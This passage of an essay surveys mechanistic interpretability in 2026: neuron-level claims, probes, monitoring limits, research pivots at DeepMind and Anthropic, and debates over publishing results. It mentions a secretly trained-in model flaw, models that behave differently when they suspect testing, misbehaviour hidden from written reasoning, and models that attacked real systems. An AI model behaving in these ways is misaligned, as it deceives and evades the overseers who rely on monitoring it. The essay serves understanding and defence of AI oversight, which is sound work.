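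In October 2026 Cammarata, one of the field's founders, challenged its usual assumption in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which argues that superposition was mostly a misreading and that researchers can study neurons directly. He now works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools. In 2023 his project at OpenAI found that only about 1.7 per cent of a language model's neurons were interpretable, by its most generous measure. Using better tools on a newer model, Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job when they fire strongly in a given direction, and that only 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. He calls these figures preliminary and says they depend on what counts as a single job.

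His favourite example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to both cats and cars and had long been a standard illustration of tangled networks. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article on the essay, the neuron was detecting a V shape common to both.

In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reported measurements on another Qwen model. AI agents ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a short description of each. Given only the description, another model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. In a stricter test, Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off, which made the model worse, and then replaced its strong activity with the activity the description predicted. This undid 73 per cent of the damage that the method could have undone.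 They also found that removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activity raised prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. Bushnaq's warning applies here, since a small rise in error can correspond to a large loss of computing power when a model is already good.

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, says that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. His figure and Cammarata's differ by a factor of about ten thousand because Cammarata is counting parts that somebody can describe, while Hilton seems to mean the computation as a whole. Similarly, a person could describe the job of every employee in a large company and still be unable to say how the company decides which products to make. Forecasting reliability requires something closer to Hilton's measure, because dangerous behaviour usually depends on the interaction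 of many parts.

Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. The November study addresses part of that criticism, but Cammarata co-wrote it, and it comes from the same company as the essay.

### Gains in diagnosis

The practical results so far are mostly in finding and correcting faults. In an Anthropic experiment, one team secretly trained a flaw into a model and several others tried to find it. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. In September 2026 Ai2, a non-profit AI institute, reported that Goodfire had used Ai2's open models to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples, and had tested fixes that preserved the model's broader gains from training.

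New tools also keep appearing. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens" for reading out the concepts a model represents partway through its calculation. They found that it revealed the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions, though they ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

Some of the gains needed hardly any explanation of how the model works. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours quotes Nanda as calling *probes* "really simple, really boring" but effective. A probe is a small classifier that learns to recognise one thing, such as a harmful request, from a model's internal activity. Like AlphaFold 2, it learns from examples, so its user doesn't have to know how the model produces that activity.

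Companies evidently want more of this. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke several times with Goodfire in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI staff were struggling to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches. OpenAI explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to the same report. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside groups that would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. In both cases, OpenAI sought an explanation of the system after building it.

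### Amodei's date and Nanda's doubts

In his essay, Amodei gave Anthropic the goal that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". He also said he would bet strongly that interpretability would become an "MRI for AI", a dependable way to diagnose even very advanced systems, within five to ten years (2030 to 2035). The goal is much earlier than the bet, so it is better read as a target for his staff than as what he most expected. He worried that AI as capable as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027, before the tools were ready.

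Nanda, by contrast, has been more pessimistic about the ambitious version of interpretability since mid-2024, according to *Neel Nanda*, a profile by the research training programme MATS. In the interviewer Robert Wiblin's summary, Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision is "probably dead" because he sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from reverse-engineering whole networks to problems whose solutions they could test on current models.

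One of Nanda's reasons came from work at Anthropic, where researchers wanted to know how Claude would behave if it did not suspect it was being tested. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), a talk from the same month, he pointed out that a simple method, pushing the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, had worked better than complex ones.

A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team had aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching bad behaviour that a model does not mention in its written reasoning and finding the causes of past behaviour.

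When Lindsey wrote, Amodei's goal had four weeks left if "by 2027" means the start of that year, or thirteen months if it means the end. Anthropic had not reached it. Lindsey describes monitoring as something to improve, evaluate and deploy, and several of the team's recent investigations began after a model had attacked real systems. The task was also getting harder. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

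Reliable detection is hard when failures are rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, and a monitor correctly classified 95 per cent of harmful conversations and 95 per cent of harmless ones. In a million conversations, it would catch 95 of the 100 harmful ones but also raise about 50,000 false alarms. Developers can reduce false alarms by combining monitors, but a method that describes neurons well could still be far from a dependable safeguard.

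Nanda's forecast looks better so far, although Anthropic's change of direction supports it less than it seems to. Lindsey's stated reasons for the change are that safety work needs help now and that other ways of monitoring are getting worse, not that full understanding is impossible. Nanda's forecast could also be partly self-fulfilling, because an aim that the largest teams have set aside will probably take longer to achieve, just as the laser took decades while hardly anyone worked on it. If Cammarata is right, those teams set the aim aside just as it was becoming feasible, though Nanda called Cammarata's work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture.

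Amodei and Nanda disagree less about safety than their forecasts suggest. Amodei wanted a diagnostic scan, which doesn't require a complete explanation, and Nanda wants interpretability to be one of several safeguards.

Reliability might even come without an explanation that a person could read. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan at the Alignment Research Center to detect structure as training adds it to a model and feed that structure into a program that estimates how often the model would fail catastrophically. Developers would then train the model to lower the estimate. Ordinary testing detects a failure only when one turns up in a sample, but this method is supposed to work even if none ever has. Winer presents the plan as a hoped-for sequence of steps, several of which still need to be invented.

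### Whether slow understanding holds AI back

The forecast that poor understanding would slow AI has done worst, since AI reached its present level in programming and mathematics while researchers could explain only a small part of what happened inside it. In 2017 the researcher Ali Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy in a well-known talk. Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, replied that useful devices, such as the steam engine, have often come before the theories that explain them. Developers have since improved networks much as engineers improved steam engines before Carnot, by trying changes and keeping the ones that worked.

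A weaker version of the forecast is still plausible. Amodei points out that the law requires an explanation for some decisions, such as those on mortgages, and that fear of rare mistakes keeps AI out of other sensitive work. Poor understanding of how AI systems work could therefore delay their use in some industries. It could also lead companies or governments to hold a system back, but that would be a choice about acceptable risk rather than a technical limit.

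### Whether publishing helps to build stronger AI

If explanations help people build stronger systems faster, publishing them could do harm as well as good, and safety researchers disagree about whether to withhold some results. Those in favor of withholding can point to H3, where a finding about how transformers recall text became part of a rival design within about a year. Nobody can take back a published idea, and a more efficient design helps every developer, including careless ones. Some companies also intend to profit from such findings. Amodei says Anthropic will try to use interpretability commercially for "a unique advantage", and Goodfire wants to use it to steer what a model learns during training, instead of finding out afterwards.

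Supporters of publishing can reply that H3 is a rare case, and that even it may not have depended on interpretability. Engineers had been testing networks on recall for years before anyone found an induction head, so Fu and colleagues might have designed something similar anyway. Secrecy would also most hinder the people whom safety depends on. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several universities and small non-profits wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) together, which would hardly have been possible if each organization had kept its results to itself. They expect the field to serve both scientific and engineering goals, but think many problems must be solved before it delivers most of the practical benefits.

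The evidence so far supports publishing most interpretability results, because developers have gained more from computing power and trial and error than from anything interpretability has explained. That is partly because the explanations have been incomplete. If Goodfire's plan to steer training works, developers could use the same knowledge to remove a fault or to add an ability, and publishing each result would need its own justification. Companies may also keep their most useful findings to themselves, in which case the public record would understate how much interpretability has helped developers.

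### What should shorten the lag, and what may not

Researchers who study a trained network have advantages that no neuroscientist has. They can record every neuron at once, silence any of them and try any input. They know the exact strength of every connection, which the worm's connectome leaves out. They can also run a thousand different experiments on identical copies of the network. Many of these tests take seconds, while a fusion researcher may wait a decade for the next machine.

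AI can do much of the labour too. Tigges and colleagues used agents to write neuron descriptions, which people used to do one neuron at a time. Wiblin says the field has grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years. The historical cases suggest that lags end quickly when somebody is seriously trying and tests are easy to run. Interpretability now meets both conditions, so once an explanation exists, the lag should be short by historical standards.

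Even so, an explanation may not give anyone a design. Training already finds most of the mechanisms that researchers have explained without help, and a hand-written version is usually worse. An explanation helps a builder only when it reveals something that existing designs lack, as it did for H3. Explanations can also go out of date, since developers replace their large models every few months. The explanation for modular addition did not carry over to networks with different training settings.

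The field may also lack the shared outline that Korzekwa found in communities close to a breakthrough. Its leading researchers disagree about whether the basic unit of a network is a neuron, a combination of neurons or something else. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, November 2026) argues that the hard part is deciding what counts as a circuit, a question that much of the field treats as a detail. By Korzekwa's distinction, that would make the field confused and not just uncertain, though Newcomen built a working steam engine while scientists were still confused about heat.
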